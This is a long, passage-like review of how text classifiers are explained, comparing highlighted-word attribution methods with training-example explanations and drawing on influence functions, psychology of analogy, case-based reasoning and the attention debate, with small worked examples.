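# Explaining text models by training examples or by highlighted words

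## Highlighted words and training examples as explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a text received its label. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems, have therefore developed methods for explaining single predictions. Most of these methods score how important each word of the text is to the label. Others show texts from the training data, the examples from which the model learned. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) object that word scores leave out "a key basis for model outputs: training data".

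Advocates of examples usually appeal to psychology. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) argue that people learn and justify themselves by reference to cases they know, so they should find explanations made of cases natural. This argument supports showing a case that resembles the one at hand. Whether that case influenced the model's behavior is a separate question, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing the two.

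### What a text classifier consists of

The training set is a collection of texts with labels, and the labels are usually supplied by people. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss.

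Before predicting a label, a neural model turns the text into a vector of numbers, called its representation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues take this vector from the last layer before the output. Texts with nearby vectors are similar in the model's representation, though a person may not find them similar.

### Two questions about one prediction

Feature attribution explains which parts of an input mattered. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) define it as a function that takes a text of *n* words or word pieces and returns *n* scores. A saliency map displays the scores as colour over the text. People commonly read the scores causally, expecting that changing a high-scoring word would change the output more than changing a low-scoring one.

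Example-based explanation identifies which past data bear on a prediction. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses a relevance metric *R* that gives a number to each pair of input and training example, and defines the explanation as the training example with the highest number. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of *R*, and the candidates range from plain word overlap to estimates of what retraining would do.

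Bacha and George (2025) point out in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that each kind of explanation leaves out information the other provides. A map that highlights the stripes in a picture of a zebra doesn't show whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from something unrelated in the training set. A training picture given as an explanation doesn't show which region of the picture mattered.

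### A classifier small enough to work by hand

This example uses a classifier with a three-word vocabulary and weights made up for illustration: −1 for "not", +2 for "good" and −2 for "dull". The score *s* of a text is the sum of its words' weights, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into the probability of the label "positive". The text "not good" scores −1 + 2 = +1, which gives a probability of 0.73, so the classifier wrongly labels it positive.

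The word scores are the model's weights, +2 for "good" and −1 for "not". They add up exactly to the model's score, and they show what is wrong with the model. It treats "not" as mildly negative in itself, whereas in English "not" reverses the word that follows. A model that only adds up words cannot represent that reversal, so it scores "not dull" at −3, lower than "dull" alone.

Suppose the training set has four texts. We represent each text as a list of word counts. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them, and ranges from 0 when the texts share no words to 1 when their word counts are proportional.

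| Example | Text | Label in the training set | Model's score | Loss | Cosine similarity to "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | positive | +2 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| B | not dull | positive | −3 | 3.05 | 0.50 |
| C | not good | positive (an error) | +1 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| D | dull | negative | −2 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Similarity retrieves training example C, which has the same two words as the input but the wrong label. Anyone shown C beside the prediction can immediately see that someone labelled "not good" positive. Scoring the input's words could not reveal this, because C's label is not part of the input. But C alone does not show that "good" outweighed "not", or that the model handles negation badly in general. Correcting C's label without changing the model would leave a classifier that still cannot handle "not".

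### Similar examples and influential examples

The similarity score does not show that the bad label on C caused the bad prediction. In this example the label could not have caused it, because the weights were set without any training. If a developer did fit weights from scratch to these four texts, "not" would end up with a positive weight, since both texts that contain it are labeled "positive".

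Testing the causal claim requires a different quantity, the influence of a training example on a prediction. This is the difference in the model's loss on the input when the model is retrained without that example. Retraining once for every training example takes too much computation for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a technique from statistics into machine learning to estimate the difference without retraining. They aimed to explain "where the model came from", in contrast to methods that take a finished model as given.

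Koh and Liang also used logistic regression, the same type of model as the three-word classifier, to explain why a training example's influence can differ from its similarity to the input. One reason is that examples with a high loss, which the model fits badly, affect the parameters more than those it fits well. In the table, the loss on B is about ten times the loss on C, and B also contains "not", so a gradient-based score can rank B above C even though B shares only one word with the input. The other reason is what they call the resistance of the remaining training points. If the training set held a hundred copies of C, every copy would match the input perfectly, yet removing one would change almost nothing because the other ninety-nine would keep the weights nearly the same.

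They demonstrated the gap on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so every training 7 counts as helpful for recognising a new 7 if the score drops the resistance term and keeps the product of the two images. Under the full influence calculation, many training 7s are harmful because, for the model, they are so different from the new 7 that including them in training makes it less likely to classify the new image as a 7.

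Training examples that strongly influence a prediction can still explain it poorly, though. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found that the examples with the highest influence scores are often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few recur across predictions. The five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images could have included as many as 50,000 different images, but included only 4,869. These examples are useful to a developer looking for bad data, but less useful to a user who asks about several predictions and keeps getting the same strange picture. Barshan and colleagues therefore score an example's influence on one prediction relative to its effect on the model as a whole, which raised the number of different images to 26,430. This is a sensible change, but it gives up some influence to show users more relevant examples.

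In practice, similarity and influence are easily confused. Unlike a count of shared words, a distance between representations involves the trained model, which makes it easy to slide from "the model represents these alike" to "the model learned this from that". Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who compare such distances with influence scores, state in a footnote that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence. The terminology adds to the confusion. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present a language model whose outputs they attribute to input words, concepts and training data, but when they summarize how a developer would use it, the data step is to retrieve similar training data.

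Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between similarity-based and gradient-based rankings of training examples for two text classifiers. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared similarity and influence rankings for language models that generate text. They measured similarity with a search-engine score of word overlap so that it would not depend on the model. With 100 prompts and 100,000 training documents, the top 100 documents by similarity and the top 100 by estimated influence shared only 11 on average for the model OLMo2-1B. Two unrelated rankings would share 0.1 on average. For some prompts the rankings agreed almost completely, and for others not at all.

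Some of that disagreement may come from error in the influence estimates, which approximate the effect of retraining without actually doing it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by training pairs of small language models, one with and one without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. A list of "influential" examples is therefore a hypothesis about the model, though a better-motivated one than a list of similar texts.

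### Prototypes and counterfactuals

Surveys also count several other methods as example-based explanation, including prototypes. These are examples that represent a whole class or data set, such as a handful of typical negative reviews. Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model, in which case the prototypes describe the data rather than explain a prediction. Some classifiers, however, predict by comparing each input with prototypes, which makes the prototypes part of how the classifier reaches its prediction.

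Counterfactuals are harder to classify. A counterfactual is a version of the input that has been changed, ideally as little as possible, so that it gets a different label. For "not good", replacing "good" with "dull" lowers the score from +1 to −3 and makes the label negative, while deleting "not" raises the score to +2 and leaves the label unchanged. These changes show that the prediction depends on "good", which was already clear from the word scores.

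*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, lists counterfactuals among its example-based forms because the user sees a complete instance. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) object that counterfactuals are imaginary instances and "essentially offer feature-based explainability". Their argument is stronger when the question is what training data contribute, because an invented text was not in the training set and so can neither have influenced the model nor expose a bad label.

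One exception is a method that searches the training set for the closest example of a different class, which the older literature calls the nearest unlike neighbour. In the three-word case, if "different" means that the model's prediction differs, this neighbour is B, and its text, "not dull", is the same text that the word swap produced. Poché and colleagues report that training sets are usually too sparse to contain a text that differs from the input in just one informative way, and nearly all published methods generate one instead.

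### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that NLP researchers had been conflating the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

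Jacovi and Goldberg use an imagined system to show why user studies cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful to the model or only plausible. The system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and they would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked. They conclude that human judgments measure plausibility, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is.

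Hanawa and colleagues apply both standards to retrieved examples. To be plausible, an example must at least have the label that the model predicted, since a picture of a dog would be a confusing reason for the label "cat". To be faithful, the choice of example must at least depend on the model. Example C is plausible because it has the same words and the predicted label. It is not faithful, because a comparison of word counts would return C for any classifier, even one with random weights or one that had never seen C. A common measure would miss this failure. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) defines the relevance of an explanation as the average similarity between the input and the examples shown, and C gets the highest possible score on that measure.

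Showing neighbours is faithful when the classifier predicts by looking up neighbours. For other models, *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) offers a weaker defence: most learning methods give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a similar past case is at least some evidence for the prediction. This seems right, but evidence for a prediction does not describe how the model arrived at it. The defence also assumes that users can see why two cases count as similar, which they often cannot do when similarity is measured by distance between neural representations.

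Highlighted words have no automatic advantage over training examples. The word scores for the three-word classifier are exactly faithful only because the model is a sum. For a neural network, they are approximations that need checking. Even faithful scores can mislead people. When Schuff and colleagues showed people coloured words and asked how important each had been to the model, the answers varied with irrelevant factors such as word length.

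## Reasoning from past cases in psychology and early AI, 1972 to 2008

Su, Li and Lease (2023) make the usual appeal to psychology in *Wrapper Boxes*, arguing that people naturally reason by analogy, so explaining a prediction by particular training examples is "intuitively appealing". They connect this to case-based reasoning, in which a person or program solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and adapting its solution.

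Besides this opening claim, the argument requires that people use past cases when they reason, that being shown a case spares them some work they find hard, and that they can see how the case resembles the new one in the respect that matters. Psychologists had good evidence on all three points by the early 1990s. But experiments on human analogy cannot show whether the model relied on the case.

### The sources behind the claim

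Su and colleagues cite Newell and Simon, Schank, Kolodner, Aamodt and Plaza, and Sørmo and colleagues. These sources support the claim unevenly.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) describes problem solving mainly as search. The solver compares the present state with the goal and looks for a step that reduces the difference, a strategy called means-ends analysis. Recalling a similar past problem has at most a small part in this account, which makes the book an odd source to cite for reasoning from past cases.

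Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, wrote *Dynamic Memory* (1982) about how one event reminds people of another. In one of his examples, a man complains that his wife never cooks his steak as rare as he wants, and the listener remembers a barber in England who would not cut his hair as short as he asked. In both stories, someone asks for an extreme and the person serving him won't provide it. Schank concluded that people file experiences in memory under goals and the ways those goals fail. His student Janet Kolodner used this principle to build a program that stored events from the working life of the American Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, and she later wrote a standard textbook on case-based reasoning. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza published the field's usual description of how case-based reasoning works in 1994.

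Much of the support in this tradition comes from anecdotes and working programs. A program that reasons from cases proves that the method can work, but it's weak evidence about how people reason. The experiments are better evidence of that.

### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a stomach tumour and has to destroy it with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, both with prompting.

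Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress that has many roads leading to it. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the explosives. He divides his army and sends a small group down each road, and they all arrive together. In the first experiment, ten students read this story and the experimenters told them to use it as a hint. All ten proposed the converging rays, compared with none of the ten students who read no story. In a larger, written version of the experiment, 76% of those who read the story gave a complete or partial version of the solution, compared with 8% of those who did not.

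So people can use a case from a remote domain if someone tells them to. Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would do so without being told. They had 27 students memorise three stories, the second of which was the fortress story, in what looked like a memory test. All the students then tried the radiation problem, but only 12 were told that one of the stories might contain a hint. Eleven of those 12 found the solution (92%), compared with 3 of the other 15 (20%). Two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling 32.1 and 33.5 of its 43 statements on average.

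These samples are small, but the advantage of the hint is large and others have replicated it, including Bauernschmidt in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) summarised the early studies and reported that about 10% of people solved the problem without a story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a general hint.

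These findings favor example-based explanation. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe analogical problem solving as retrieving a past problem, mapping its parts onto those of the new one, and learning from the comparison. A system that shows a training example beside a prediction does the retrieval, the step at which most people in these studies failed. Showing the example also suggests that it is relevant, much as the hint did.

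The user still has to do the mapping, and another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments suggests that this is not trivial. Twenty students worked on the radiation problem for ten minutes, then read and recalled the fortress story, then went back to the problem. Reading the story while the problem was fresh didn't make its relevance obvious. Only 35% produced the solution on their return, a further 30% did so after the hint, and 25% never did. (The remaining 10% had solved it before reading the story.)

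Text classification should be easier than the radiation problem in one respect, because a film review and a training example taken from other film reviews belong to the same domain, whereas tumours and fortresses do not. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that novices in fields such as statistics and programming often use worked examples as guides, and that spontaneous transfer is much rarer between dissimilar domains. The failure rates for the radiation problem therefore probably overstate how often a user would fail to see the relevance of a well-chosen review.

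Cases can also lead people to bad answers. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching medical solution is to cut a path to the tumour, which the problem explicitly rules out. Yet 80% of students who read the tunnel story proposed some such operation, compared with 43% of the others. In the written experiment, students who read the helpful fortress story also proposed fewer solutions other than the converging rays, an average of 1.17 against 2.12 for students who read no story. A training example labelled "positive" might likewise draw a user toward "positive", whether or not the label is right, and keep them from considering other readings of the text.

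### Surface likeness and shared structure

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory defines an analogy as a match between systems of relations, regardless of whether the objects in them are alike. The fortress corresponds to the tumour because each is the target of an attack, even though one is a building and the other is tissue. The theory also predicts that people value connected relations, such as a chain of causes, more than isolated ones. A surface match shares objects and simple events but not the causal structure that connects them.

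Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus tested whether people retrieve and judge cases by the same kind of likeness. In one of their original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla with featherless arrows and misses. Karla sees that he wants feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. They wrote four kinds of matching story:

- The literal match has an eagle and a sportsman in place of the hawk and the hunter, with the same plot.
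- The analogy has a country that wins peace by selling computers to the neighbour that attacked it.
- The surface match has an eagle that gives a sportsman her feathers in return for a promise, and then dies from a bolt that carries them.
- The match in events only has a country that sells computers to its neighbour and then falls to missiles which those computers guide.

In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 original stories mixed with 12 fillers. A week later they read 20 new stories, each matching one original, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Separate groups rated how similar the stories in each pair were and how sound the match was. The experimenters explained soundness as how well one could predict the second story from the first.

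| Kind of match | What the two stories share | Original recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Objects, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Analogy | Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Surface | Objects and events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Events only | Events | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

People recalled stories mainly because of shared objects, though they judged the matches mainly by plot. Across the 80 pairs, soundness ratings had essentially no correlation with recall (0.008). Similarity ratings correlated much more strongly with soundness (0.69) than with recall (0.17), so perceived similarity does not explain which stories people recalled. In a further experiment, stories that shared almost nothing but objects with the original still led people to recall it more often than analogies did (17% against 7%). This is evidence against Schank's view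 that memories are organized by goals and causes. His steak and haircut example may be memorable because such remindings are unusual.

Other experiments gave less extreme results for retrieval. Gentner and colleagues note that Holyoak and Koh (1987), using variants of the radiation problem, found surface and structure about equally important for retrieval, while only structure affected whether people could apply the story. Surface retrieval is also not always a handicap. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) point out that many everyday remindings are mundane, as when one bicycle reminds someone of another, and that in such cases surface and structural likeness occur together. Their model of memory, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), first compares summaries of what each stored case contains, which takes little computation, and then checks the best candidates for matching structure.

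A search by word counts closely resembles the first stage of MAC/FAC and has the same weakness. By word counts, the three-word classifier's training text "good" is closer to "not good" than "not dull" is. But "not dull" is the better analogy, since "not" reverses a word of praise or blame in both phrases. A user who wants to know how the model handles negation would learn more from it. A system that retrieves by shared words therefore saves people the effort of searching, but its results are not much better than what they would have remembered themselves.

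The soundness ratings suggest that people can recognise a good match when they see one, at least in short stories that any student can follow. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that even ordinary similarity judgments involve the same alignment of structure as analogies. In mathematics, however, Gentner and colleagues report that Reed (1987) found people sometimes rated a problem with a similar cover story but a different method as more useful than one that shared the method. Gentner and colleagues suspect that these people lacked the knowledge to recognise the better match, and cite work by Novick in which expert mathematicians rejected misleading problems more readily than novices did. If they are right, a similar radiology report will help a radiologist more than it helps the patient.

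Showing several cases may help. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, gave some people two stories with the same solution and had them describe the similarities. Those who worked out the common principle were much more likely to apply it to a new problem. A single story did little to help, even with an instruction to summarise it, a statement of the principle or a diagram. This supports showing two or three training examples that share the relevant pattern but differ in other ways. An input's nearest neighbours may not fit that description.

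### Categories as stored examples

Classifying a text is more like recognising a bird or a disease than solving a puzzle. A separate body of psychology research covers how people categorise things, and one of its main theories would give much stronger support to the argument for examples.

On the exemplar account, people store individual members of a category and classify a new item by its similarity to all of them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential version in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), and Robert Nosofsky generalised it in 1986. In Nosofsky's model, the distance between a new item *i* and a stored item *j* is a weighted sum of their differences on each feature *k*:

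*d*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ |*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ|

Here *w*ₖ is the attention a person gives to feature *k*. (This form is for features that people can attend to separately, such as shape and size.) Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate *c*:

*s*(*i*, *j*) = e^(−*c* · *d*(*i*, *j*))

With two categories and no bias toward either, the probability of choosing A is the item's total similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to everything stored:

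P(A | *i*) = Σ_{*j* in A} *s*(*i*, *j*) / Σ_{*j* in A or B} *s*(*i*, *j*)

In the main rival, the prototype account, people compare a new item with a single summary of each category, such as its average member. Medin and Schaffer designed categories on which the two accounts disagree. Each item has four features, each coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The typical A item is 1111, so a prototype theorist expects 1110, which matches it on three features, to be easier than 1010, which matches it on two. But 1110 differs by one feature from two members of B, while 1010 differs by one feature from two members of A and from no member of B. If every mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2 (a value chosen here for illustration), the exemplar formula gives a probability of 0.76 for putting 1110 in A and 0.92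 for 1010. Medin and Schaffer's subjects did make fewer errors on 1010.

However, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) fitted the same kind of data about as well with a model in which people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. Smith and Minda (2000) reanalysed thirty data sets that used Medin and Schaffer's design, and argued that such small, poorly separated categories encourage people to memorise every item. The evidence suggests that people sometimes classify by remembered examples, and that how often they do so depends on the categories and how much practice they have had.

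In the exemplar formula, each stored item adds its own similarity to the sum, so removing the items most similar to the input would change the answer most, at least while the attention weights stay fixed. In the example above, deleting 1100 from category B raises the probability of putting 1110 in A from 0.76 to 0.86, while deleting the distant 0001 changes it by less than 0.001. A person who classified this way could truthfully explain a judgment by naming the most similar cases. If the person used a prototype instead, a similar case would illustrate the category, but the person would not have consulted it. Most neural text classifiers don't sum similarities to stored training examples when they predict, so this reason for naming similar cases doesn't apply to them.

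### The case-based reasoning cycle and the goals of explanation

Case-based reasoning programs do consult their past cases. Aamodt and Plaza described the procedure as a cycle of four steps. Suppose an estate agent's program has to price a house:

1. Retrieve: the program finds the most similar houses in its records of past sales.
2. Reuse: it takes their prices as a starting point and adapts them, perhaps adding something for an extra bedroom.
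3. Revise: someone tests the proposed price against the market and corrects it if necessary.
4. Retain: the program stores the new house and its final price for later use.

Retrieval usually relies on nearest neighbours, and the result depends on how much each feature counts. Suppose the new house scores 8 for location and 5 for floor space, one past sale scores 8 and 9, and another scores 5 and 5. If both features count equally, the second sale is closer, because its total difference is 3 and the first sale's is 4. If location has a weight of 0.8 and floor space 0.2, the weighted differences are 0.8 for the first sale and 2.4 for the second, so the program retrieves the first. Someone has to choose these weights or learn them from data.

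Showing the retrieved sale tells the user where such a program got its price, though a full explanation would also include the adaptation. If a neural network priced the house instead, an agent could then look up a similar sale to support the figure, and the user might see an identical display. Frode Sørmo and his colleagues had terms for the difference between these two uses of a past sale.

Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt (2005), in *Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, organise explanations by the goals they serve. An explanation serves transparency if it tells the user how the system reached its answer, and justification if it gives the user reasons to think the answer is a good one. The other goals are to show why a question the system asks is relevant, to clarify the concepts it uses, and to teach the user about the domain. A comparable sale can justify the price a network predicts without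 showing how the network reached it. Sørmo and Cassens (2004) had already used these goals in *Explanation Goals in Case-Based Reasoning* to identify limitations of offering the case as the explanation, even in systems that reason from cases. Later papers cite this group for the claim that people reason by analogy, but its work on the goals of explanation is more useful.

### Neural networks paired with case-based systems

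By the late 1990s, neural networks often predicted more accurately than older methods but did not explain their answers, while case-based systems could at least show a precedent. In their survey *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) date the first true pairings of the two to 1999, when two groups independently proposed using the network to predict and the cases to explain.

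Rich Caruana and colleagues in the United States worked on a network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. They represented each patient by the activity of the network's hidden layer, which lies between its inputs and its output. They measured the straight-line distance from a new patient's representation to that of each patient in the training data, and offered the closest as the explanation. Many NLP researchers still compare representations in much this way. The paper discussed how doctors might use such cases but, as Keane and Kenny note, reported no detailed results or user trial.

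In South Korea, Chung-Kwan Shin and Sang Chan Park kept the original input features and used the network to decide how much each should count. They began with data on the yield of semiconductor production. One of the four weights they compared, sensitivity, comes from switching a feature off. For each training example, the method records the network's prediction, sets feature *i* to zero, and records how far the prediction moves. The weight is the average of these changes over the *n* training examples:

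*S*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ |prediction − prediction with feature *i* set to zero|

A nearest-neighbour search then uses these weights to find the cases to display. If switching off location changes the network's house price estimates a lot and switching off floor space hardly changes them, the search favours past sales in similar locations. Shin and colleagues thought sensitivity and a related measure called activity worked best, though the ranking varied between data sets.

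A sensitivity weight is global (the same for every query), which is a serious limitation if the model relies on different features for different inputs. Floor space, for example, might matter a great deal for city flats and very little for farmhouses. Park and colleagues (2004) obtained clearly better results with local weights, which varied from query to query, but they trained a network to produce the weights, so their method could not explain an existing model. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, derived local weights from an existing network. They made many slightly altered copies of the query, had the network label each one, and fitted a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients showed which features mattered near that query, and were used as the weights in the search for cases. LIME, a well-known feature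 attribution method published in 2016, builds local linear models in much the same way, without citing this work.

Feature attribution and example-based explanation were closely linked in these systems, since feature scores determined which examples the user saw. The Irish group also questioned whether the nearest case is always the best one to show. For predictions about whether a drinker was over the legal alcohol limit, they considered cases that lie between the query and the decision boundary. If the network predicts that someone is over the limit, a similar person who drank less and was still over it makes a stronger argument than a closer match who drank slightly more. The argument is stronger because that person drank less, not because of anything the network learned from them. A few early user tests found some value in case-based explanations, though Keane and Kenny complain that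 most papers included no user tests.

### Whether the case is the model's reason

Weights taken from the network make retrieval depend on the model, unlike a plain comparison of word counts. But the network still makes its prediction without consulting the cases, which a separate search finds afterwards. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), the same two Dublin researchers accept that pairing a network with a case-based system is "much closer to justification than transparency". Their tests compared weighting methods by how often the nearest-neighbour system agreed with the network's predictions. Such agreement is useful, but two systems can reach the same answer in different ways.

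The three-word classifier shows how much model-based similarity can differ from influence. The method that did best in those 2019 tests compares cases by how much each feature contributes to the output. For this classifier, the contributions are the word scores. Comparing contributions instead of word counts uses more information about the model. It raises the cosine similarity between the training text "good" and the text being explained from 0.71 to 0.89, because they share the word the model relies on most. But it lowers the similarity of "not dull" from 0.50 to 0.20, even though a gradient-based influence score can rank that text first because of its high loss.

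Keane and Kenny's example can cause the same confusion. A network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its nearest neighbours in the training data are images that look like 6s but are labelled 0. Keane and Kenny say that the model makes the mistake because the query looks like these training cases. That is plausible, and a developer who saw those images would be right to check their labels. To find out whether the labels caused the error, the developer would have to correct them, retrain the network and see whether it still reads the 6 as a 0.

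## How highlighted words became the usual explanation in NLP, 2013 to 2020

Few NLP researchers followed the groups that paired neural networks with past cases. When neural networks took over text classification in the 2010s, most explanations of their predictions scored the words of the input. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers on explanation from the main NLP conferences of 2013 to 2019. It classed 29 under feature importance and only 3 as showing examples. Scores from different methods usually appear as the same coloured text, but they measure different things.

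### Four ways to score a word

On a classifier that only adds up word weights, all the methods below return the weights, so it takes a slightly more complicated model to tell them apart. Suppose a developer repairs the three-word classifier by subtracting 3 whenever a text contains both "not" and "good". Let *n* be 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let *g* do the same for "good". For texts without "dull", the score is

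*s* = −*n* + 2*g* − 3*ng*

"Good" alone still scores +2, but "not good" now scores −2. The probability of "positive" is 0.12, so the classifier correctly labels the text negative.

Gradient times input is the simplest method. It takes the slope of the score with respect to a word's input value and multiplies it by that value. A neural model receives word *t* as a vector **e**ₜ, called its embedding, so the product becomes a sum over the vector's components:

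score of word *t* = **e**ₜ · ∂*s*/∂**e**ₜ

In the small classifier, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3*n*, which is −1 when "not" is present. The slope for "not" is −1 − 3*g*, which is −4 when "good" is present. These two word scores add up to −5 rather than the model's score of −2 because each includes the whole −3 penalty for the combination.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, avoids this double counting. It starts from a baseline *x*′, such as an empty text, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and averages the slope along the way:

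score of feature *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*s*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Halfway along the line, both words are "half present". At a fraction α of the way along, the slope is 2 − 3α for "good" and −1 − 3α for "not". Averaged over the whole line, these slopes give scores of +0.5 and −2.5. The scores now add up to −2, the difference between the model's score for the text and its score for the baseline. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at a finite number of points. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline.

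Word removal, also called leave-one-out, needs no gradients. It deletes each word in turn and records the change:

score of word *t* = *s*(text) − *s*(text without word *t*)

Deleting "not" moves the score from −2 to +2, so "not" gets −4. Deleting "good" moves it from −2 to −1, so "good" gets −1. These values match gradient times input only because the toy score is linear in each word separately. A neural network's score is not. Word removal can also understate the importance of redundant words. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful" and either one is enough to determine the label, deleting one changes the score little, so both may look unimportant.

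LIME, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016), deletes many random combinations of words and fits a linear model to the results. Each variant *z* has entries *z*ᵢ that are 1 for the words it keeps and 0 for the rest. LIME chooses an intercept *b* and word scores *w*ᵢ to minimise

Σ π(*z*) · (*s*(*z*) − *b* − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)²

where π(*z*) is larger for variants closer to the original. (LIME normally fits the probability of a class and limits how many words get a score. Fitting *s* keeps the arithmetic simple.) "Not good" has four variants, including itself and the empty text. If all four count equally, "not" gets −2.5 and "good" gets +0.5. If each deletion halves a variant's weight, the scores become −3 and 0.

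| Method | "not" | "good" | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −4 | −1 | One forward and one backward |
| Integrated gradients | −2.5 | +0.5 | One forward and one backward per point, often dozens or hundreds |
| Word removal | −4 | −1 | One for the text and one per word |
| LIME, equal weights | −2.5 | +0.5 | One per variant, often thousands for a real text |
| LIME, closer variants weighted more | −3 | 0 | The same |

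In all five rows, "not" matters most. The rows differ on "good", even in its sign. When "not" is present, "good" makes the text more negative, but averaged over texts with and without "not", it makes them slightly more positive. Neither answer is wrong, but a reader who sees "good" in a pale colour cannot tell which one the developer chose. Danilevsky and colleagues also raise the concern that the linear model fitted by methods like LIME may work quite differently from the network it explains.

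### The dispute over attention

Many NLP models of the period already contained numbers that looked like word scores. An attention layer, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2014, gives each position *t* in the text a nonnegative weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies each position's representation **h**ₜ by its weight and passes on the sum, Σ αₜ**h**ₜ. Researchers often coloured words by these weights and presented the coloured text as an explanation of the model's output.

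Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared attention weights with gradient scores and word removal using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews and a recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word and carries information along), the average τ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with word removal. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. The correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processes each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network's representation at the position of a word such as "waste" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a high weight there is not a weight on that word alone.

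In their second test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

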